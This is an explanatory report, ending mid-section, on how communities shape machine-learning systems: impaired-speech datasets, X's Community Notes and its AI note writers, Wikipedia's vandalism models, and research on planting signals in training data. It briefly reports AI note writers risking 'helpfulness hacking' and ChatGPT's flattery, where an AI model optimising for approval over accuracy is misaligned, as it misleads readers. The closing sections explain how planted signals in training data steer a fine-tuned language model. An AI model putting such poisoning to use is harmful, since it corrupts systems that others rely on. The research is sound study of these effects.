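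The conditions also affect speech differently. People with Parkinson's often speak quietly and at a flat pitch, sometimes almost in a whisper. ALS tends to cause a mix of muscle weakness and stiffness. In Down syndrome, the shape of the tongue and jaw affects speech, and a speaker's errors can be inconsistent, which probably makes them harder for a system to learn. Until 2023, the largest English collection that researchers could share for training and testing held 22 hours of speech from 16 people, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025).

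The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "how do you spell exercise" and the recogniser writes "how do you feel exercise", one of the five words is wrong and the rate is 20%. Zheng and colleagues point out that another system wrote "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning but has a higher error rate of 40%. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that word error rate alone cannot show whether a recogniser is useful to somebody.

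### How the project collects speech

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund the project, and the university runs it. Volunteers first talk to a mentor, who checks whether their speech is impaired. Of the first 746 people with Parkinson's who signed up, mentors turned away 463 because their speech was within normal limits (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*).

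Participants record at home on their own phones or computers. They read commands for a digital assistant and sentences from novels, and answer questions such as "What are your hobbies?" Anyone who can't read the screen can repeat each sentence after a synthetic voice. Mentors ask participants to talk as they would on the couch with their family after a long day, rather than perform for the computer. Many people can speak more clearly for a while if they try, and a recogniser trained only on their best efforts might fail when they are tired.

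A transcriber then listens to each recording and corrects the text to match what the person said. Speech-language pathologists also rate some of each speaker's recordings for intelligibility, breathiness and other qualities. A participant who makes 600 recordings receives $180, and a caregiver who helps receives up to $90, both in Amazon gift codes, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*.

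The Speech Accessibility Project reports on its home page that about 2,000 people had sent in recordings by the end of September 2025. The current release contains 1,090 hours from about 1,130 of them. That is slightly more than the 1,000 hours that project leader Mark Hasegawa-Johnson considered enough for a recogniser "that really works", according to Speech Technology's *The Speech Accessibility Project Could Open Doors Literally*.

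The five funders receive the data first. Other companies, universities and nonprofits can apply with a one-page proposal and a signed agreement. According to the Speech Accessibility Project's *FAQ on using our data*, all recipients may use the recordings to develop commercial products. They must not try to identify the speakers, and they must protect the data from theft and delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws. The project also says each of the five companies has committed to using the data to improve its own products.

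### Research models

Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues ran the first test on people with Parkinson's. A recogniser trained on 960 hours of audiobooks got 36.3% of their words wrong, compared with only 3.4% for typical speakers. When the researchers instead trained the same underlying model on 151 hours of the project's recordings, the error rate fell to 23.7% on new speakers reading new sentences. The error rate was only 5.2% on sentences that other people had read in the training recordings, but the researchers called that figure too optimistic because the model had learned those sentences.

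Individual error rates varied widely around the 23.7%. Of the 42 people in the test, 25 had lower rates, but the recogniser got 67% of one person's words wrong and 93% of another's.

In 2025, 22 teams entered the project's first open competition. The winner's word error rate was 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 without further training by the organisers. The recordings may not account for all of the improvement, since the winners started from a different model, Nvidia's Parakeet. The five best entries had average error rates of 10.1% for people with Parkinson's and 7.4% for people with ALS, down from about 17% for both. Zheng and colleagues gave no separate figures for Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke because speakers with Parkinson's had recorded three-quarters of the test and too few people with those other conditions were included.

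Many of the recordings were also fairly easy to understand. Of the recordings they assessed in the project's first release, clinicians rated 76% as within normal limits for intelligibility. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) found a similar skew in the competition's data. A recogniser can therefore score well on average while failing the people who are hardest to understand.

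The second competition, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted for 2026, has more varied speech, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2026). It mainly uses the character error rate, the share of characters that are wrong, because this agrees better with human judgements, as the Speech Accessibility Project explains in the rules. One entry isolates the effect of the recordings much better than the first competition did. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, tested Parakeet before and after training it on the project's speech, about 950 hours in all. These are the character error rates for 41 people whom the model had not heard in training:

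| Condition | Speakers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% |
| All | 41 | 12.2% | 6.1% |

The training halved the errors overall, but the figures for individual conditions are much less certain, especially the one for stroke, which comes from four people.

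Nguyen and colleagues also grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech, and tested a similar model on sentences that were not in its training data. Training reduced the character error rate from 2.4% to 1.9% for the easiest group and from 51.9% to 30.6% for the 26 hardest speakers, who gained the most. So 1,000 hours may be enough for many people with these conditions, but probably not for those with the most severe impairments.

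The overall error rate on the same new sentences was 6.4%, but that figure pools all the text, so it gives more weight to people who said more. Weighting the four groups by the number of people in each gives about 10%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether error rates like these are low enough for everyday use.

### Products in use

In January 2025 Microsoft reported that the accuracy of Azure AI Speech, a service that other companies build into their software, had improved by 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025). Microsoft had compared the new version with the one customers were using, checked that the new version was no worse at recognizing typical speech, and begun to release it. Neither Waymo nor Facebook has publicly linked outsiders' recordings to a measured improvement in a comparable product.

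But Microsoft's announcement gave no error rates and did not name the condition that gained only 18%. If the percentages refer to reductions in errors, a recogniser that got 50 of every 100 words wrong would still get 41 wrong after an 18% gain.

Zoom, which is not one of the funders, tested its own speech recognition service against competitors' on the project's data in 2026. *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us*, by Zoom's chief technology officer (Huang, 2026), reports word error rates of 5.72% for Zoom's service, 11.99% for the better of two Azure services and 21.68% for an OpenAI model. Huang writes that Zoom did not tune its service for the benchmark, but doesn't say whether Zoom had trained it on any of the project's recordings. If it had, repeated sentences could have made the service look more accurate than it is, as happened in the project's first test. Huang also gives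 no rates by condition, so a customer with cerebral palsy can't tell which service would transcribe their speech most accurately.

The other four funders do not seem to have published comparable figures for their products. Apple researchers have used the project's data to train models that rate qualities such as breathiness, and Apple announced a feature called "Listen for Atypical Speech" in 2024, according to AbilityNet's *Breaking barriers*. But Apple also collects recordings from users of its assistive voice features, as its *Improve Assistive Voice Features & Privacy* describes, so even if the feature improved, the project's speakers couldn't tell whether their recordings had helped.

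### Google's Project Euphonia

Google launched Project Euphonia to collect this kind of speech in 2019, four years before the Illinois project. By February 2025 it had over 1.5 million recordings from about 3,000 speakers, according to *Project Euphonia* (Martin, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025). Only Google's researchers can use the recordings. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues explain that the speakers' original consent did not cover sharing them with anyone else.

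The recordings work as training signal. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added about 1,000 hours of them to roughly 100,000 hours of other speech. The word error rate fell from 10.7% to 7.3% for people with mild impairments, from 29.5% to 19.6% for moderate ones and from 48.1% to 31.3% for severe ones. Recognition did not get worse for typical speakers. But when the researchers gave the new recordings the heaviest weight they tried, the error rate for people with mild impairments rose to 15.1%, higher than without them.

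This was a research model, and Tobin and colleagues did not report putting it into a product. Other companies can't repeat the experiment with the same recordings, and the speakers can benefit from them only through what Google decides to build or publish. According to Google Research's *FAQ*, Google has stopped collecting speech for Euphonia, released its recording and training tools, and sends new volunteers to other projects, including the Illinois one.

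For some conditions, the Illinois project is almost the only source of recordings that outside researchers can use. *CANDOR* (2026), which brings together dysarthric speech in 15 languages, includes 166 speakers with Down syndrome. All but one come from the Illinois project, as do 97 of the 111 speakers who had a stroke. However, the project started with English and was only expanding to Spanish in 2025, according to Martin and colleagues. Euphonia also recorded 132 speakers of Spanish, French, Japanese and Hindi before Google stopped collecting.

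### Adapting a recogniser to one person

Both projects can help build a recogniser that understands people it has never heard. The alternative is to train the recogniser further on one person's recordings. Tobin and colleagues compared the two approaches using a small model. It got 38.2% of words wrong at first, 26.4% after training on other people's disordered speech, and 11.3% when they adapted it to each speaker. Their general model trained with the Euphonia recordings was about 14 times as large and got 17.5% wrong. Earlier, Google Research's *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (2021) reported improvements of up to 85% from personal models in certain domains.

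Google offers personal models through an Android app, Project Relate. These may still be the best option for somebody with severely impaired speech. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* explains that many people with ALS would rather talk than spell out messages on a device because talking is faster and a voice conveys mood and humour.

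A personalised model requires each user to make recordings before getting any benefit, and some conditions make this harder by affecting reading, dexterity or stamina. A disease such as ALS keeps changing the voice, so the model can become out of date. A better general recogniser helps people who cannot manage the recordings, or who are phoning a company whose system has not been trained on their voice.

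Short, repeated commands may need less work. For the 30 speakers on whom their model performed worst, Nguyen and colleagues found a character error rate of 5.8% on sentences the same person had recorded for training, but 29.0% on new ones. The contrast is exaggerated because they chose those speakers by the model's errors. Still, someone who mostly wants to control the lights and the television could benefit from recording those commands.

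### What the speakers give and get

A voice recording can identify the speaker even without a name attached. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that many people will not contribute to a database that anybody can reuse for any purpose. Earlier collections often addressed this by forbidding commercial use, but the project aims to improve products, so it relies on its data agreement instead. It publishes details such as age and race only as totals.

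This protection has limits. If a speaker withdraws, users of the data must delete the recordings and leave them out of future experiments, but the project's published terms do not mention models already trained on them. State privacy laws also keep the project from recruiting in Texas, Washington and its home state, Illinois.

Making 600 recordings is a lot of work for people who find speaking tiring, and it pays $180, or 30 cents per recording. The project has tried to reduce the burden by giving some groups shorter sentences, offering the option to read single words instead of answering questions, and setting no fixed schedule. Some participants have reasons besides money. One told Parkinson's News Today (*Project working to improve speech recognition software seeks patients*) that taking part was "my way of paying it forward" to others with the disease. That is a good reason to contribute,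 but it doesn't settle whether the pay is fair.

The funders get a lot for what they pay the speakers. Paying 2,000 speakers in full would cost $360,000, not counting caregivers, mentors and transcribers, and the payment is credit at Amazon, one of the five funders. In return, the companies get early access to data they can use in products they sell. The best defence of this arrangement is that others can use the data too. Zoom could test its product against Microsoft's, and Nguyen and colleagues could build a competitive recogniser from a public model. Their live version ran on ordinary processors with a typical delay of about a second, so smaller companies could afford to offer something similar.

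The speakers also have more influence over this project than people who unknowingly label images for a company. Focus groups and disability organisations helped write the prompts. In May 2026 the project began recruiting people who are deaf or hard of hearing through Gallaudet University, and people who stutter through AImpower.org, a nonprofit that sees itself mainly as their advocate (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). The University of Illinois still decides which applicants receive the recordings, and each company decides which of its products to train on them.

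## Community Notes and Wikipedia's edit filters

Nothing changes for people who record their voices for the Illinois project until a company trains on the recordings. Volunteers on the social network X and on Wikipedia have more direct influence. On X, they rate short corrections to other people's posts, and an algorithm combines the ratings to determine which corrections the public sees. On Wikipedia, editors labelled thousands of edits as damaging or harmless, and models trained on those labels help other editors find vandalism.

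### How a note gets onto a post

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Other users see a note under the post only if it earns the status "helpful".

At first Twitter simply counted votes, and a note needed 84% of them to be favourable. Researchers pointed out that an organised group could exploit this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the algorithm that replaced it. The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

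predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The rater's and note's viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, so their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. Contributors never state their politics. The algorithm searches for the numbers that reproduce the existing ratings with the least error, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints.

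The note term is the popularity that the other parts can't explain. If it is at least 0.40, the note counts as helpful and appears under the post. If it is −0.08 or lower, the note counts as not helpful. Notes in between are labeled "needs more ratings".

Suppose the general average is 0.4, every rater term is zero, and every rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Two notes each get nine helpful ratings out of ten:

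| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from viewpoint +1 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from viewpoint −1 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note term | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted rating from viewpoint +1 | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Predicted rating from viewpoint −1 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Status | Needs more ratings | Helpful |

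Both notes would have appeared under the old rule. Note A fails under the new one because all its support came from one side, and its viewpoint accounts for nearly all of that support. The real algorithm also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for note terms as for viewpoints, so ratings are attributed to viewpoint wherever possible. In this example the penalties would lower note B's term slightly but change neither result.

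The algorithm leaves out many raters before its final calculation. The 2022 version kept a rater only if at least 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional outcome, and this and similar filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. The filters keep out careless and malicious raters, but they could also exclude someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

Ratings contain little information, but they are enough here because the algorithm only has to determine whether people on both sides find a note helpful.

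### Effects on misleading posts

In a Twitter survey in December 2021, users who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old voting rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a larger survey the following April, which set a lower bar for including notes, those chosen by the algorithm reduced agreement by 26%. Wojcik and colleagues also report a randomised experiment on the live service, in which people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

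Later studies found larger effects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. These studies followed whole posts, while Twitter's experiment compared individual readers. A larger effect on whole posts is plausible, because each person who doesn't repost something also keeps it from their followers. But a note doesn't reach people who saw the post before the note appeared and never come back to it.

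A note can also be rated helpful without being true. The best evidence that helpful notes tend to be accurate is a 2024 study, also cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It came out before X let AI systems write notes.

### Why most notes never appear

Only about 10% of Community Notes by human writers reach helpful status, and another 9% end up as not helpful. The rest stay in a middle category, where the public doesn't see them. Even these figures leave out most of the notes that few people have rated.

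Miller and colleagues found that 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for helpful status. More raters could help some of these notes reach that status. The other 46% had enough ratings, but people with different viewpoints did not agree on them strongly enough. An accurate note on a divisive subject can fail for the same reason as note A. This is a drawback of requiring such agreement, which also stops one side from publishing whatever it likes.

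The rule makes crude manipulation harder. A hundred accounts that always vote together would be assigned the same viewpoint, and their favourite notes would do no better than note A. A patient attacker could instead spend months having some accounts rate ordinary notes as one side would and others as the other side would, and then have them all vote together. The designers anticipated part of this. X publishes ratings 48 hours late, and in the 2022 version only ratings made before a note had a status counted towards a person's record, so a new account could not build a good record by copying others.

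Blocking a note is probably easier than promoting one. If two of the four supporters with viewpoint −1 had rated note B unhelpful, its note term would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, and the public would not have seen it.

### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Anyone can now build one, but it has to pass an entrance test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Enough of them must also get a good score from a model trained on past ratings. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 went on to publish notes for people to rate.

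After that, human ratings determine how many notes each AI may write. X scores an AI by subtracting the number of its notes that people found unhelpful from the number they found helpful, then dividing by its total number of notes, ignoring unresolved notes with few ratings. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would score about 1.4% by the same measure, so an AI that writes many notes has to satisfy raters far more reliably than the average person does. Contributors see a label on AI-written notes and rate them like any others, but AIs cannot rate notes themselves.

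The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, owned by SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. One model selects posts that are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then research the post and draft notes, with help from sources users suggested, and other models reject weak drafts. Once a note is published, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

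In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, but received only 22% of contributors' ratings. That low share matters because Li, De and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI systems could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. The early deletions save volunteers some time, but a note can now be deleted because of three people's first impressions, even if its ratings might have improved later.

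On posts where both the Community Writer and another writer left a note standing, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. But it depends on users to flag or question a post, for example by asking Grok whether the post is true. Half of the posts in its largest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived, though a tenth arrived within nine minutes of being posted. An outside AI writer that Li and Bakker (2026) tested in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* was slower than human writers, but its notes did better than theirs after the researchers adjusted for how many people saw them.

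Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to what people write, which is mostly right. But if the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of helpful notes in September 2026, everyone else wrote 48% of a total 1.86 times the old one, or about 89% as many as a year earlier. "Everyone else" includes other AI writers, so helpful notes by humans probably fell by more than a tenth.

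Li and colleagues had also warned that people might lose interest in writing notes once AI wrote most of them. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some may have given up competing with it or never seen the post. Another 30% of these posts had notes only from humans, so the system would still lose a lot without human writers.

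### Training a writer on the ratings

Li and colleagues, who included several members of X's staff, proposed using ratings not only to screen finished notes but also to train the models that write them, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers would first train a model to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. They would then put these predictions through the formula X uses for real ratings to get a predicted note term, and adjust the writing model to produce drafts with higher predicted note terms. A draft that only one side would like would earn little reward, just as note A did.

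SpaceXAI has done something like this. It trained CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two drafting models, on Community Notes data to write notes that people find helpful. Miller and colleagues do not say whether the predicted note term served as the reward, and they acknowledge that they made only limited comparisons between writing techniques. Choosing the right posts and deleting bad notes early would also raise the Community Writer's success rate, so its success is weak evidence about the training.

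A model trained to earn good ratings may learn to be persuasive instead of accurate, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". ChatGPT's flattery was a similar problem. Requiring agreement across viewpoints should discourage notes that flatter one side, but it won't prevent mistakes that both sides find plausible. To detect those, someone would have to check the AI's notes against the facts without using ratings.

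Contributors can now also give the AI more specific feedback. In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). A written suggestion can state the correction, such as "the quote is from 2019."

### Labelling edits on Wikipedia

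Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and changes usually go live immediately. Volunteers called patrollers look through them for vandalism. Halfaker and Geiger (*ORES*, 2019) calculated that checking all 290,000 daily edits across every language, at ten a minute, would take 483 hours a day. ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, reduced this work by estimating the probability that each edit was damaging, so patrollers could check the worst-looking ones first. Halfaker led its development at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia.

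Editors who wanted a model for their language asked the Foundation's team for one and recruited other volunteers to label a sample of edits. The labelling tool hid who had made each edit, to reduce prejudice against newcomers. Patrollers also explained that "damaging" was too crude a category, because it grouped newcomers who broke a rule by mistake and needed friendly advice with vandals who needed to be stopped. The team therefore added a question about whether the edit was made in good faith, and trained a second model on the answers. The volunteers had gone beyond supplying examples and changed what the system was supposed to learn.

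The English damage model used 19,445 labelled edits, of which 743 were damaging. Given one damaging and one harmless edit chosen at random, the model would score the damaging one higher about 92% of the time. Patrollers could choose a threshold to suit their workload. At one setting, they would check about 120 of every 1,000 edits. About 26 of those would be damaging, and the model would miss another eight or nine damaging edits. The flagged edits would include far too many false alarms for a program that deletes edits automatically, but patrollers would have 88% fewer edits to check than if they reviewed them all.

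### What the editors found wrong

After ORES launched in Italian, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report its mistakes. Within hours they began sorting the reports by theme, and one theme was corrections to the verb "to have". ORES treated "ha", the Italian for "has", as laughter and therefore as a sign of vandalism. The Foundation's team removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words and released a better model. No single report would have revealed the cause so clearly, and the team doubted it would have found the fault without the patrollers.

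Basque editors noticed after a year that a model for rating article quality gave too much weight to category links. When the team removed that feature, the model's test scores fell slightly, but editors reported that its ratings matched their idea of quality better. A company that judged updates by test scores alone would probably have rejected this change.

Editors could also test how ORES scored an edit by changing one fact about it and requesting a new score. In one example, the estimated probability of damage rose from 6% to 9% when the same edit came from an anonymous user. When people complained that ORES was biased against anonymous editors, the team used this method on a set of test edits. One type of model flagged nearly all of them as damaging when their authors were marked as anonymous. A different type still distinguished good edits from bad ones, and the team used this result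 to reduce the problem. People who suspected Perspective of bias could also send it altered sentences, but they had no say in how Jigsaw retrained it.

### From labels to reverts

The Foundation has since moved to a new family of models called Revert Risk, which learn from editors' ordinary work. If an editor reverts (undoes) a change, the change counts as a bad example, so nobody has to label anything.

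In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect vandalism on about 8.6 million edits in 47 languages, or roughly 183,000 per language. They tested it on edits from the following week. Given one edit that editors had reverted and one they had not, the new model ranked the reverted edit as riskier 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES. It was also fairer to anonymous users. Editors reverted anonymous edits about eight times as often as other edits, while ORES flagged them 20 times as often and the new model nine to ten times as often.

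This comparison favours the new model, however, because the researchers measured how well each model predicted reverts, which the new model had been trained to do. ORES had instead been trained on editors' answers about whether edits were damaging. In a September 2023 mailing-list discussion quoted by Albon (2023) of the Foundation, Halfaker objected that a revert is a poor sign of vandalism. Editors also revert honest mistakes and changes they disagree with. In his preliminary results, Revert Risk did significantly worse than the old models at helping patrollers on English Wikipedia. Halfaker built ORES and may be attached to it, but his result is compatible with the published one, since a model can be better at predicting reverts and still be worse at finding vandalism.

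Halfaker also asked whether the Foundation had consulted the community about giving up the distinction between good and bad faith. Luca Toscano, an engineer working on the change, replied that the old models were still available, that nobody had asked for work on them in almost two years, and that most had never been retrained on newer data. Albon added that after years of effort the old approach covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis. That gap is a strong argument for the change in smaller languages, whose editors had no model at all, but a weaker one in English, where editors had already done the labelling.

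The change made the system harder to inspect. Toscano confirmed that ORES's temporary replacement did not let people alter a fact about an edit and see the new score, because the logs contained no sign that anyone relied on this function. He offered to add functions back if somebody gave a good reason. But an audit tool may be valuable even if people use it only every few years, when they suspect a problem.

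A single model also works much better in some languages than in others. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, a page on the Foundation's public task tracker, the team set a separate threshold for each wiki so that Revert Risk would flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverted. At that false alarm rate, it caught 97% of the reverted edits in Lithuanian and 80% in German, but only 30% in Malay. Labels from Malay editors might help, but the move to Revert Risk was partly meant to avoid collecting labels for each language.

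### Who can change the rules

Wikipedia's editors have considerable power over how they use a model. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer wrote PatruBOT, a program that automatically reverted any edit that ORES scored above a set threshold. It reverted many good edits. Editors collected its mistakes on a public page and agreed that it should stop, and a volunteer administrator blocked its account without the Foundation's help. A bot with a stricter threshold later replaced it. Dutch editors at first opposed a model for rating articles, but agreed to a trial once they learned that each person could choose whether to use it.

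The Foundation decides which models exist. Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge that nobody could put a model on ORES without their team's approval, and the team never had more than three paid staff and three volunteers. The Foundation also limits some of the choices it leaves to editors. Local administrators who choose the multilingual model for Automoderator, which reverts edits automatically, can only set its threshold between 0.85 and 1, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The lower limit reduces how badly a wiki could repeat PatruBOT's mistake. When the Foundation prepared to add this model, it planned for Automoderator to stop on the affected wikis until a local administrator chose new settings and switched it back on.

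On X, contributors' ratings determine whether a note is shown to the public, even if SpaceXAI's own AI wrote it. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check whether a note deserved its status. But the company wrote the formula and set the score a note needs to be shown, which is 0.40. It also decides who may contribute, how many notes each AI may write and which posts the AI writers receive. If X raised the threshold to 0.50, many notes would disappear even if every contributor voted as before.

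The company also has an advantage in using contributors' data. SpaceXAI trained CN Grok on Community Notes data. Outside developers can use the published ratings to study the system and build small models that predict which notes will succeed, but X's rules forbid them to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as Grok) on X's content, including posts.

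## How much data a group needs, and of what kind

Jigsaw's engineers made a toxicity filter noticeably fairer by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia. A speech recogniser trained on a far bigger collection, about 1,000 hours of recordings, still got almost a third of the characters wrong for the speakers it transcribed worst, so the amount of data isn't all that matters. Researchers studying algorithmic collective action have worked out how large a group must be to change a model through its members' own data, although they mostly study an easier task than the one these communities face.

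### Planting a signal

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) consider people whose data a company already uses for training. Suppose some freelancers on a job site want its software to tag them as web developers. They all put an unusual symbol in their résumés and list "web developer" as their skill. When the site retrains its classifier, the classifier may learn to tag anyone whose résumé contains the symbol as a web developer. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal.

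Their first theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the group's success, which is the chance that the classifier assigns the chosen label to an ordinary résumé once somebody adds the symbol:

success ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

- α (alpha) is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary data that might already contain the signal.
- Δ (delta) measures how strongly ordinary data containing the signal point to some other label. It is the biggest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the group's label, so it runs from 0 to 1.
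- ε (epsilon) measures how imperfect the classifier is. At 0, it always picks the most likely label in its training data. At 0.1, it may behave as if those probabilities were off by up to 0.1.

If a site has a million résumés and the group has 10,000 members, α is 1%. In this example, 0.1% of the other 990,000 résumés, or 990, already contain the symbol, all 990 point firmly to another skill (Δ = 1), and the classifier is perfect (ε = 0). The middle factor is then 1, and the guaranteed success is 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%. Counting gives the same figure. At worst, the 990 résumés determine the classifier's prediction on texts that account for 990 of the group's 10,000 members, or 9.9%, which leaves 90.1%.

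The table repeats the calculation for other groups and signals:

| Group's share of the data | Signal in 0.01% of other data | Signal in 0.1% | Signal in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 0.1% | No guarantee |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.0% |

Choosing a signal that is a tenth as common helps about as much as recruiting ten times as many people. The figures in the table are minimums, so a real group may do better. A worse classifier lowers them slightly because it follows its training data less closely. At ε = 0.1, the figure in the middle of the table drops from 90.1% to 87.6%.

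Members often can't set the label, for example because the site assigns skills itself. Then only members who already have the right label can help, by adding the symbol. The guarantee also depends on how likely any given résumé is to have that label. If every résumé had at least a 50% chance of being a web developer's, the group of 10,000 could still count on 90% success, but if that minimum were 10%, the guarantee would fall to 10%.

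### Résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They took DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 25,000 of the résumés to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. In some of these training résumés, they inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words.

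When they also changed the label, training on fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to make the model reliably give the chosen label to new résumés with the dash. When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the label, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, the model listed the chosen skill but did not consistently rank it first.

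Three other results fit the theory. The text-only method worked much better after the researchers scrambled some of the other labels, because the group was then competing with weaker evidence. Both methods worked less well when the model made fewer passes through the training data. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, because the symbol was unique however often it appeared.

A music experiment shows even more clearly that groups of the same size can have very different effects. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who add a new song to their own playlists to get a streaming service to recommend it to others. The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists. They measured amplification, the share of other people's playlists for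 which the model recommended the song divided by the share of playlists the fans had changed.

Fans added the same song to about 200 playlists (0.02%) in each of three cases, but the effect depended on where they put it. Putting it at the same position in every playlist had no effect, and neither did putting it at a random position. Putting it straight after the least popular song in each playlist gave an amplification of almost 23.

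The model learns which songs tend to follow which. A song inserted in fifth place follows a different song in almost every playlist, so it never becomes the leading candidate to follow any of them. But nearly half of the songs in the dataset appear only once, and a single insertion after one of these can be the model's strongest evidence about what comes next.

The effect was still small in absolute terms. Amplification peaked at about 25, for fans with 0.025% of the playlists, so the model recommended their song for roughly six playlists in every 1,000. That could be a lot for an unknown musician. The fans would also need to know which songs are rare, but rough information was enough. A group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the full effect by using public stream counts from 2024, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

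### Mistakes, privacy and rival groups

Hardt and colleagues assumed that everyone in the group follows the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong symbol or put the right one in the wrong places. In some cases, enough mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than a group twice as large in which 40% did. Yet the larger group had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of the data, against 0.225%), so the mistakes themselves seem to have done some harm. This is a good argument for the Illinois speech project's slow checking, in which a transcriber listens to every recording.

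Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, point out that Hardt's group would need information it usually lacks, such as how common its signal is among everyone else. In their approach, members pool their data to estimate this, so the group can calculate its chances before anyone takes a risk. Estimates from 10,000 people are better than estimates from 100, so the number of members matters as well as their share. They also found that success rises in steps as the group grows, because a signal can take several forms and each needs a different group size to succeed.

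Companies can make all this harder, sometimes for good reasons. One example is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examined its effect on collective action. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as showing that differential privacy can impede a group's success. A small disability group could face a difficult choice, since the protection its members want for their recordings might also reduce what the model learns from them.

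Battiloro and colleagues studied several groups acting on one classifier. Each group's guarantee depends on the size of the other groups and on whether their data attach a different label to the same signal. Groups can strengthen each other or cancel each other out, depending on whether their aims are compatible.

### Why a community usually needs more

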